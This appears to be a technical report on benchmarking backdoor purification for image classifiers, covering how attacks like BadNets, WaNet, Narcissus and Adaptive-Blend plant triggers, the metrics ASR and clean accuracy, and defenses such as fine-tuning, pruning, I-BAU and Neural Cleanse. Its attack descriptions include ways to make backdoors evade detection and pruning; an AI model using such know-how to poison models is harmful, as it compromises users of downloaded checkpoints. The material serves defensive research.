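# Benchmarking backdoor purification: attack success rate against clean accuracy

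## Backdoors, purification and the two quantities a benchmark measures

A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the output the attacker wants when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Purification means changing a trained model's weights to remove a backdoor while keeping the model's normal performance. To compare purification methods, researchers plant known backdoors in many models, run each method on each model, and measure how often the trigger still works and how accurate the model remains on ordinary inputs.

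Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of trained weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attack for each case. A dishonest contractor returns a backdoored network to the customer, or a dishonest publisher uploads one to a public repository. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that in 2016 more than 13.7% of the deep-learning projects on GitHub reused at least one pretrained network.

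### How an attacker plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided evenly among the classes. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to output "bird" whenever a picture has a small white square in its lower right corner. The attacker pastes the square onto 500 training images that do not show birds and changes their labels to "bird". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, is 500/50,000, or 1%.

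The victim then trains on the whole set as usual. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average error over all the images. Ordinary visual features are enough to predict the labels of 49,500 of them. The other 500 have labels that don't match those features, and the only useful thing these images share is the square, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to predict "bird" whenever the square is present. Gu and colleagues examined a backdoored network for handwritten digits and found filters in its first layer that appeared to detect only the trigger.

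A careful user will test the finished classifier on images held out from training. None of these has a white square in the corner, so the backdoor never shows, and a larger test set without the trigger would not reveal it either. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defenses, reports a clean accuracy of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 for an honestly trained PreAct-ResNet18, a small image network common in this literature. A competent attacker's copy would score about the same. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases the error fell slightly. The same networks gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of triggered images. With traffic signs, a yellow square on a stop sign made the network classify it as a speed-limit sign about 90% of the time, while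 average accuracy on unmarked signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%.

### Changed labels, and control of the training run

The white-square attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. Anyone who looks through the training data may notice a truck labeled "bird". A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. In the running example, the attacker would put the trigger on 500 of the 5,000 bird images.

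This is much harder to do, since the network can recognize a bird without the square. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried the plain patch attack on target-class images only. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one target class.

Attacks also differ in how much of the training the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker only alters or adds training examples, and someone else trains the model. This can work even if the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of its training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that, under those conditions, adding about 50 poisoned examples to some 600,000 face images gave a success rate above 90%. An attacker who controls the whole training run can also change the training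 objective, mix in special examples at every step, or optimize the trigger and the weights together. Someone who downloads a checkpoint usually can't know which kind of attacker to expect.

### The attacks that recur in benchmarks

BadNets, the patch attack already described, covers a corner of the image. Blended, introduced by Chen and colleagues, is less visible because it mixes a whole picture, such as a cartoon cat, faintly into the image. For an image *x*, a trigger picture *k* and a blend ratio *α*, the poisoned image is *αk* + (1 − *α*)*x*. Both are dirty-label attacks that need only data poisoning, and each uses the same trigger on every image.

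SSBA uses a different trigger for each image. To create these triggers, Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained a network to hide a short text string in each picture as invisible noise. They argued that many defenses had worked only because every poisoned image carried the same trigger. SSBA changes labels but not the training procedure.

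*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) slightly warps the image with a smooth, fixed distortion that people rarely notice, instead of adding a pattern to it. The attacker controls training and uses a "noise mode", in which some training images get a different, random distortion but keep their true labels. This forces the network to respond only to the exact trigger warp. Without noise mode, the networks learned pixel-level traces of the warping, and an existing detection method detected the backdoor. The final CIFAR-10 model had 94.15% clean accuracy and a 99.55% attack success rate.

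Three clean-label attacks deal in different ways with the difficulty that Turner and colleagues ran into. The simplest, SIG, uses more poisoned images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, added a faint wave of light and dark stripes to traffic signs of the target class. For handwritten digits they used a gradual change of brightness instead, and there the attack weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target-class images carried the signal. They put the requirement for label-changing attacks at 1–4% of samples. (The two percentages have different bases: 20% of one CIFAR-10 class is 2% of the training set.)

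The label-consistent attack (LC) makes the poisoned images harder to classify from their natural features, so the network relies on the trigger. Turner and colleagues first perturbed each target-class image just enough to mislead a classifier but not a person, and then added the trigger.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) computes its trigger, a faint noise pattern that makes a stand-in model more confident that an image belongs to the target class. The trigger therefore already resembles the features the network learns for that class. Poisoning 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a 97.36% attack success rate, compared with 3.21% for LC with the same number of poisoned images. Clean accuracy was 95.20%, against 95.59% for an unpoisoned model. Part of the attack's success comes from applying the pattern at three times its training strength during the attack.

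Adaptive-Blend is designed to evade defenses that detect poisoned images by their internal representations, which tend to form a separate cluster. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) kept the true labels on half of the training images that carried the trigger, so that the trigger alone no longer determined the label. They also cut the trigger picture into 16 pieces and blended a random half of them faintly into each of these images, using the full trigger only in the attack. The strongest clustering defense they tested found 96.4% of the poisoned images in a plain Blended attack but only 6.9% in Adaptive-Blend. The stealthier attack succeeded less often, 76.5% of the time compared with 89.0% for Blended.

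### What the defender has, and what purification is not

In most purification benchmarks, the defender has downloaded a checkpoint and can read and change its weights. The defender also has a tuning set, a small collection of trusted clean examples. In several of the methods that Wu and colleagues ran, this set was 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. In *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call access to clean held-out data a standard assumption in the field. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, cannot see the poisoned training data, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor.

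This rules out data filtering, which searches a training set for poisoned examples before anyone relies on a model trained on it. Nguyen and Tran exclude such defenses because in their scenario a third party has already trained the model. Filtering also requires training a new model, whereas a purification method has to repair the existing one. When Qi and colleagues report that a filter cut the success rate of Blended from 89.0% to 5.7%, the second figure is for a model retrained on the filtered data.

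Model detection tests whether a network contains a backdoor and leaves the network unchanged. Input filtering screens each incoming image after deployment and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger, but the backdoor stays in the weights. Some methods fit more than one category. Neural Cleanse, for instance, looks for a backdoor by reconstructing possible triggers, and a defender can then use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. Pang and colleagues write of "model sanitization" and Wu and colleagues of backdoor removal or mitigation, and these terms all cover what this report calls purification.

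### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Write *f* for the model, *T(x)* for the image *x* with the trigger added, *t* for the target class, and *D* for a test set of images *x* with true labels *y*. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{Clean accuracy}(f)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D: f(x)=y\}}{\#D}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, counted over images that do not belong there anyway:

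$$\text{ASR}(f)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D: y\neq t,\ f(T(x))=t\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D: y\neq t\}}$$

Base ASR is this figure for the backdoored model before any defense, and residual ASR is the same figure after purification:

$$\text{Base ASR}=\text{ASR}(f_{\text{backdoored}}),\qquad \text{Residual ASR}=\text{ASR}(f_{\text{purified}})$$

Readers need the attack success rate (ASR) both before and after purification, because base ASR varies between attacks. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Qi and colleagues, base ASR was 99.9% for BadNets and 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend, so a residual ASR of 20% would be a drop of 79.9 percentage points for BadNets and 56.5 for Adaptive-Blend.

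Without the condition *y* ≠ *t*, ASR counts correctly classified images of the target class as successful attacks. In CIFAR-10, 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show birds. If the target is "bird", a good classifier will label most of these images "bird" with or without a white square. A clean model that recognizes 94% of them would be credited with 940 successful attacks, an ASR of more than 9% with no backdoor present. No purification method could get below that figure without making the model worse at recognizing birds. With 200 equal classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, the error is at most half a percentage point. Turner and colleagues include the exclusion in their formula, and Barni and colleagues define success in the same way. Shorter definitions, such as those of Chen and colleagues and Abad and colleagues, leave it unstated.

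Even with the exclusion, a clean model's ASR is not exactly zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes fall on the target class. The unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model of Zeng and colleagues misclassified 4.41% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.49% of non-bird images would be classified as "bird". They measured an ASR of 0.44% for this model and 0.13% on Tiny ImageNet. A trigger can also cause mistakes by degrading the image. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on traffic signs, their clean network's accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. The sensible goal for purification is therefore the ASR that a clean model would have with the same trigger, and differences of a few tenths of a point near that level probably mean little.

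Neither attack success rate (ASR) nor clean accuracy can rank defenses alone. If the target class is "bird", ASR counts a triggered frog image as a failed attack whether the model classifies it as a frog or a truck, so a method can lower ASR by making the model worse at everything. In the extreme case, a defender could overwrite the weights so that the network outputs "truck" for every image. Residual ASR would be exactly zero, lower than a clean model's, but clean accuracy would be 10%. Ranking by clean accuracy alone fails because a defender who leaves the backdoored model untouched loses no accuracy.

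Real methods fall between these extremes. Pang and colleagues found that model sanitization worked against a variety of attacks but significantly reduced accuracy. Zeng and colleagues argue that this loss is unavoidable for Narcissus because its trigger contains features as persistent as those of the target class itself, so accuracy falls before the trigger is removed. A combined score such as the defense effectiveness rate (DER) requires deciding in advance how to weigh a loss of accuracy against a fall in ASR. Because a method can remove a backdoor by erasing what the model has learned, a low residual ASR counts in its favor only when considered together with the clean accuracy it preserves.

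## The purification methods that benchmarks compare

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure a suspect model's attack success rate, and the tuning set gives little help in locating a backdoor. A purification method therefore relies on an assumption about how a backdoor differs from everything else the network has learned. It may assume that the backdoor sits in neurons that clean images rarely activate, or that a small patch can produce the target label. An attacker who can violate the assumption has a good chance of keeping the backdoor.

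Most of the methods are easier to describe if we split the network into a feature extractor and a linear classifier. The feature extractor *φ*, with weights *θ*, turns an image *x* into a list of numbers called its features. The linear classifier, with weights *w*, turns the features into one score per class. Θ stands for all the weights, and 𝓛 for the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct label.

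### Plain fine-tuning and linear probing

Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the *n* images of the tuning set *D*<sub>c</sub>:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(w^{\top}\phi(\theta;x),\,y\big)$$

Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to make the network forget the backdoor behavior, which no longer appears in its training data. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data (epochs) control how much fine-tuning changes the network.

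This approach is limited because the model has little left to learn from clean images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a network carrying a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. In the last convolutional layer, the size of the weights barely changed for most of the 512 neurons. The gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights, were very small, and no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others. A higher learning rate moves the weights further, but the network may then overfit the small tuning set and lose accuracy.

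Linear probing trains only the classifier *w* and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. This can work if triggered images have different features from real target-class images. But if the extractor gives a frog with a white square almost the same features as a bird, any linear classifier that still recognizes birds will also call the frog a bird. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) plotted the features of models with a Blended backdoor. Triggered images formed a separate group when the poisoning rate was 10% but mixed with the target class when it was 1%.

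### Attention distillation (NAD)

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses two copies of the backdoored model. It fine-tunes one copy on the tuning set and then freezes it as the "teacher". The other copy, the "student", trains on the same images while learning to have its strongest internal activity in the same parts of each image as the teacher.

A convolutional layer produces a stack of *C* two-dimensional maps, called channels, each showing how strongly one feature is present at each position. NAD squares the values and adds up the channels to get a single attention map for layer *l*:

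$$\mathcal{A}(F^{l})=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F^{l}_{i}|^{2}$$

Squaring gives extra weight to the strongest activations. The distillation loss is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's after scaling both to length one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}(F_T^l,F_S^l)=\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2}\right\|_2$$

The student minimizes its ordinary classification loss plus *β* times the sum of these distances over several layers. A larger *β* makes the student imitate the teacher more closely.

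The teacher comes from plain fine-tuning and may still have a working backdoor, so NAD depends on fine-tuning having reduced the trigger's effect on the attention maps. Both networks also see only clean images, so NAD needs the backdoor to affect those maps even when no trigger is present. In the original experiments, Li and colleagues set *β* separately for each attack, an advantage a defender would lack. They also trained with random crops and blanked-out patches, and suggest that the black borders these crops add may resemble the BadNets trigger and help a model unlearn it. Part of the effect of any tuning method may therefore come from its data augmentation.

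### Sharpness-aware tuning (FT-SAM)

Zhu and colleagues propose FT-SAM to change the weights that plain fine-tuning leaves in place. In their experiments, neurons with large weights tended to be the most involved in the backdoor. They attribute this to large weights allowing the trigger's features to override the normal ones. FT-SAM therefore disturbs large weights more than small ones during fine-tuning.

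It builds on sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change to them. For a weight change *v*, the objective is

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\|T_{\Theta}^{-1}v\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta+v),\qquad T_{\Theta}=\operatorname{diag}(|\Theta_1|,\dots,|\Theta_d|)$$

where 𝓛(Θ) is the average loss on the tuning set. The inner maximization looks for the most damaging change within a budget *ρ*, and the matrix *T* makes the budget proportional to each weight's size. Each training step has two parts. FT-SAM first approximates the worst change from the current gradient:

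$$v=\rho\,\frac{T_{\Theta}^{2}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\Theta)}{\|T_{\Theta}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\Theta)\|_2}$$

It then computes a new gradient at the disturbed weights Θ + *v* and uses it to update the original weights Θ. Because *T* appears squared in the numerator, a weight twice as large as another gets four times the disturbance for the same gradient. The model may fit the tuning set almost perfectly at Θ but not at Θ + *v*, so the second gradient can be large enough to change the weights.

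The budget *ρ* sets the strength, but a value that works in one paper may not work in another. Min and colleagues had no access to the original code when they ran their comparison, so they wrote a simplified version called FT+SAM. They found the original *ρ* of 2 too weak on CIFAR-10 and raised it to 8.

The assumption about large weights can also fail. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a clean-label attack with a faint pattern over the whole image. FT-SAM has difficulty with this attack, and a plausible explanation given in the paper is that the backdoor is spread over many features instead of concentrated in the neurons with the largest weights.

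### Feature Shift Tuning (FST)

If triggered images and target-class images have the same features, a defense has to change the feature extractor. Min and colleagues first tried two simple ways to do this. In FE-tuning, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, froze the classifier, and trained only the extractor. This lowered accuracy because the extractor had to learn features that suited an arbitrary classifier. In FT-init, they also started from a random classifier but trained the whole network, and the features often changed too little.

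FST lets the classifier learn but pushes it away from its old weights, *w*<sub>ori</sub>:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[\mathcal{L}(w^{\top}\phi(\theta;x),\,y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w_{\text{ori}}\rangle\Big\}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w_{\text{ori}}\|_2$$

The inner product ⟨*w*, *w*<sub>ori</sub>⟩ multiplies each new classifier weight by the old weight in the same position and adds up the results. It is large when the two classifiers point in the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

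The algorithm keeps the backdoored extractor and starts with a random classifier. On each batch of clean images, it updates the extractor using the classification loss alone and the classifier using that loss plus the penalty. The penalty's gradient is *αw*<sub>ori</sub>, so every step subtracts a small multiple of the old classifier's weights from the new ones. The algorithm then rescales *w* to the length of *w*<sub>ori</sub>.

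Without this last step, the optimizer could make the penalty arbitrarily negative by growing *w* in the direction opposite to *w*<sub>ori</sub>, and the penalty would dominate the classification loss. With the length fixed, the penalty equals *α*‖*w*<sub>ori</sub>‖² times the cosine of the angle between the old and new classifiers, so the optimizer can reduce it only by changing the direction of *w*.

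The penalty affects the extractor only indirectly. As the classifier's weights turn away from their old direction, the extractor has to produce different features to keep clean images correctly classified. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push apart the features of triggered and clean images, but a defender has no triggered images, so they use the old classifier's weights as a stand-in for the features that the backdoored model had learned. The loss doesn't guarantee that the features of triggered frogs will move away from those of birds. The evidence that they do is empirical and includes plots in which the two groups separate after FST.

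A larger *α* forces a greater shift. Min and colleagues used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, but reduced it to 0.001 for pretrained models on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In VGG19-BN, an image network whose classifier has more than one linear layer, applying FST to the last layer alone failed to remove the backdoors, so they applied it to the whole classifier.

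### Fine-Pruning

Pruning switches off selected neurons by setting their weights or outputs to zero. In a convolutional layer, this usually means removing a whole channel. The difficulty is deciding which neurons or channels to remove.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the idea that a network can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy because it has spare capacity. If so, some neurons should respond to the trigger but stay nearly inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, least active first, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned network.

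Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changes. The next ones respond mainly to the trigger, and ASR falls while accuracy holds. Finally, pruning reaches neurons that clean images need, and accuracy drops. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, ASR fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer were gone. The defender sees only the drop in accuracy and has to use it as the signal to stop, so the permitted loss of accuracy, 4% in those tests, determines how much is pruned.

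An attacker who knows about pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that clean images use. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, and it evaded pruning. They therefore added fine-tuning on clean images, which can change the neurons that those images activate, including any that the backdoor shares. Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness because most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero for every clean image also receives a zero gradient, so fine-tuning can't change its incoming weights.

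### Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP)

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) test how much damage a small change to each neuron can do, instead of measuring its activity. They multiply the neuron's weights by 1 + *δ* and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + *ξ*, where *δ* and *ξ* are each at most *ε* in size. An optimizer chooses *δ* and *ξ* to maximize the loss on clean images.

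Wu and Wang compared a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. Under the same perturbation budget for weights and biases, the backdoored networks made more errors, and most were predictions of the attacker's target class even though no image carried a trigger. They attribute this to backdoor neurons, whose outputs are near zero on clean images but which a slightly larger weight or bias can activate.

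ANP gives every neuron a mask value *m* between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and searches for masks that preserve accuracy both with and without the worst-case changes:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha_{\text{ANP}}\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot W,\,b)+(1-\alpha_{\text{ANP}})\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot W,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here *W* and *b* are the network's weights and biases, *n* is the number of neurons, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same number. All masks start at 1. For each batch, ANP finds a damaging change with a single gradient step, then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. At the end it removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and keeps the others at full strength. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few masks to learn, and Wu and Wang used as little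 as 1% of the training data. In networks with batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values, they perturb and prune the rescaling parameters instead.

A defender chooses the budget *ε*, the trade-off *α*<sub>ANP</sub>, and the pruning threshold. A larger *ε* or a smaller *α*<sub>ANP</sub> puts more emphasis on removing sensitive neurons, and a higher threshold removes more of them. When Min and colleagues used ANP as a comparison method, they tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported results with low residual ASR and good accuracy. A real defender can't choose a threshold this way, so those results may overstate ANP's performance.

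### Pruning without data (CLP)

Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) examines only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* that a channel that detects a trigger must react strongly to a small change in the image, so it should have an unusually large constant.

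The exact constant is hard to compute, but an upper bound for channel *k* in layer *l* is easy to obtain:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\ \le\ \|w_k^{(l)}\|_2\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The term σ(*W*<sup>(i)</sup>) is the most that layer *i* can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights as a matrix and compute its stretching factor, σ(*W*<sub>k</sub><sup>(l)</sup>). They prune the channel if

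$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)})>\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}$$

where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of these factors within the layer. In a layer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, *u* = 3 removes only channels above 1.3. A smaller *u* removes more.

Zheng and colleagues tested the link on a BadNets model trained on CIFAR-10. They fed it the same images with and without the trigger and measured how much each channel's output changed. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds. However, the bound describes the worst possible input, and a channel can have a high bound for reasons unrelated to a trigger. CLP also has no clean images for checking whether it has pruned something useful.

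### Unlearning a worst-case trigger (I-BAU)

I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, looks for an image pattern that makes the model fail and trains the model to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C_\delta}\ H(\delta,\Theta),\qquad H(\delta,\Theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\Theta}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

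The inner problem is to find one pattern *δ*, no larger than *C*<sub>δ</sub>, that causes the greatest average loss when added to every image in the tuning set. The outer problem is to change the weights so that the model gives the correct labels even with *δ* added. Standard adversarial training is similar but computes a separate *δ* for each image. I-BAU uses a shared pattern because a backdoor trigger is supposed to work on any image. The defender doesn't know the target class, so *δ* is chosen only to make the correct label unlikely.

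The obvious algorithm alternates between finding the worst pattern and training against it. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times and found it unstable, with ASR varying widely between runs. One reason is that the worst pattern changes whenever the weights change, which the alternating algorithm ignores. I-BAU includes this dependence in the gradient:

$$\nabla_{\Theta}\,H(\delta(\Theta),\Theta)=\underbrace{\frac{\partial H}{\partial\Theta}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\Theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}}_{\text{effect through the changing pattern}}$$

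At an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∂*H*/∂*δ* would be zero and the second term would vanish. The term matters because a few optimization steps only get close to a maximum. Computing ∂*δ*/∂Θ directly would take too much computation, so the algorithm approximates it with a short iterative calculation. The size limit *C*<sub>δ</sub> and the number of weight updates control how strong the purification is.

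The formulation allows several target classes and makes no assumption about the pattern's shape, but it does assume that adding one bounded pattern to all images can expose the backdoor. BadNets and Blended fit this assumption reasonably well. WaNet and SSBA change each image differently, so no single *δ* reproduces their triggers. I-BAU can succeed against them only if training against a shared pattern also weakens the model's response to the real trigger.

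### Reconstructing the trigger class by class (Neural Cleanse)

The search in Neural Cleanse is more specific. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask *m* that specifies how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

For each class *t* in turn, the defender looks for the smallest mask and pattern that send clean images to that class:

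$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'),\,t)\big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The last term sums the mask values, which penalizes large triggers. The search adjusts *λ* as it runs to keep more than 99% of the images classified as *t*.

Making a clean model classify every image as "bird" takes a large change to the images. In the running example, the backdoor makes a small change sufficient, so the search should find a small pattern near the lower right corner. The defender therefore compares the reconstructed triggers for all classes and looks for one that is unusually small. The test measures each trigger's distance from the median size, in units based on the typical distance, and flags a class if its trigger is more than 2 units below the median.

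The repair uses the reconstructed trigger, either to find and prune the neurons that respond most strongly to it or to fine-tune the model on images that carry it with their correct labels. For fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these images, and trained for one epoch. This unlearning worked better than pruning in their tests, particularly when the reconstruction differed from the real trigger. The length of training and the learning rate control how strong the unlearning is, while *λ* and the cutoff of 2 determine what it is meant to remove.

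Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but Blended's trigger covers the whole image. Blended's formula is a special case of the Neural Cleanse formula, with the same mask value at every pixel. On a 32 × 32 image with a blend ratio of 0.2, the mask values add up to about 205, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch. The search penalizes such a large mask, and the outlier test may not flag the trigger even if the search finds it. In the traffic-sign tests of Wang and colleagues, detection failed once a white square trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels. WaNet's warp doesn't fit the formula because it moves pixels instead of replacing them with a fixed pattern.

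If no class stands out, Neural Cleanse leaves the model unchanged, so both scores stay the same. When a benchmark reports a residual ASR equal to the base ASR, detection may therefore have failed, with no repair attempted. The search can also be slow. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, though Wang and colleagues cut this by 75% by stopping early on unpromising classes.

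### Separating benign features first (BTI-DBF)

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoid the search over classes. Their method, BTI-DBF, begins with the features that the model needs for correct classification. It learns a mask *m* over the features of clean images:

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h(m\odot\phi(x)),\,y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(h((1-m)\odot\phi(x)),\,y\big)$$

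The function *h* is the part of the network that comes after those features. A good mask keeps features sufficient to predict the correct label and leaves out features that lead to a wrong one. The method treats the features it leaves out as possible backdoor features. It trains a generator, a network that slightly alters images, to change those features while leaving the benign ones alone. A limit on the size of the change keeps the image close to the original.

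The altered images serve as reconstructions of triggered images. Defenders purify the model by fine-tuning it on these images, with their true labels, along with clean images. They can also use the generator to help remove triggers from incoming images. The strength of the purification depends on how much the generator is allowed to change an image and on the amount of fine-tuning.

A generator can represent triggers that vary from image to image, which a fixed mask and pattern cannot. The requirement that benign and backdoor features be separable is harder to meet. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compares the losses for the two groups of features under different attacks. With WaNet, the supposed backdoor features produced a much higher loss than the benign ones, as the method requires. Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend left less prominent backdoor features. This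 fits their design, since the Narcissus trigger resembles the target class and Adaptive-Blend trains on some triggered images with correct labels. *Checkerboard* reports a more complete failure, in which the images generated by BTI-DBF spread almost evenly over all classes instead of going to the target, so the generator had not found the trigger.

### Exact purification as a reference

If a reconstruction is poor, a benchmark can't easily tell whether the repair failed because the defender lacked the trigger or because fine-tuning couldn't remove the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, include a reference that settles this, called exact purification. They give the defender the real trigger *T* and fine-tune the model on triggered images with their correct labels, using the loss

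$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\Theta}(T(x)),\,y\big)$$

A frog with a white square is now labeled "frog" in the training data, so the model has to learn the correct class for triggered images. This is a stricter requirement than not classifying them as birds.

Wang and colleagues had made a similar comparison for Neural Cleanse, repairing the same models with the reconstructed trigger and with the original one. The original gave a slightly lower ASR overall at similar accuracy. No real defender can run exact purification, since anyone who knew the trigger could simply reject images that contained it. It serves as a reference for what fine-tuning can achieve with full information, including in tests of whether a purified model relearns its backdoor. A method that damages the model can still push ASR lower, so exact purification isn't a strict limit on every score.

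The table lists the methods with the data that their original authors used where this was a fixed share of the training set.

| Method | Assumption about the backdoor | Data needed | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Further training on clean images overwrites it | Tuning set | Learning rate, epochs |
| Linear probing | Triggered images have features distinct from the target class | Tuning set | Learning rate, epochs |
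| NAD | Fine-tuning weakens its influence on attention maps | Tuning set (5%) | Distillation weight *β* |
| FT-SAM | It depends on neurons with large weights | Tuning set (5%) | Perturbation budget *ρ* |
| FST | Moving the classifier away from its old weights separates triggered from clean features | Tuning set (2% or 5%) | Penalty weight *α* |
| Fine-Pruning | Its neurons are nearly silent on clean images, or fine-tuning can change them | Tuning set | Permitted loss of accuracy |
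| ANP | Its neurons are unusually sensitive to small weight changes | Tuning set (as little as 1%) | Budget *ε*, trade-off *α*<sub>ANP</sub>, pruning threshold |
| CLP | Its channels can magnify input changes unusually strongly | None | Outlier threshold *u* |
| I-BAU | One bounded pattern, added to all images, can expose it | Tuning set | Size limit *C*<sub>δ</sub>, number of updates |
| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed pattern activates it, and few classes are targets | Clean images for the search, 10% of training data for the repair | Size penalty *λ*, outlier cutoff, amount of unlearning |
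| BTI-DBF | Its features are separable from benign features | Tuning set (5%) | Limit on the generated change, amount of fine-tuning |
| Exact purification | None, because the trigger is known | Real triggered images with correct labels | Learning rate, epochs |

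## Scores and trade-off curves

A purification method can stop a network from classifying triggered frogs as birds without getting it to classify them as frogs again. Robust accuracy measures whether the correct answer comes back. It is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, counted over the same images as ASR:

$$\text{R-Acc}(f)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D: y\neq t,\ f(T(x))=y\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D: y\neq t\}}$$

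Attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, because no triggered image counts toward both. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model puts in a wrong class other than the attacker's target. For example, if ASR is 2% and robust accuracy is 60%, that share is 38%.

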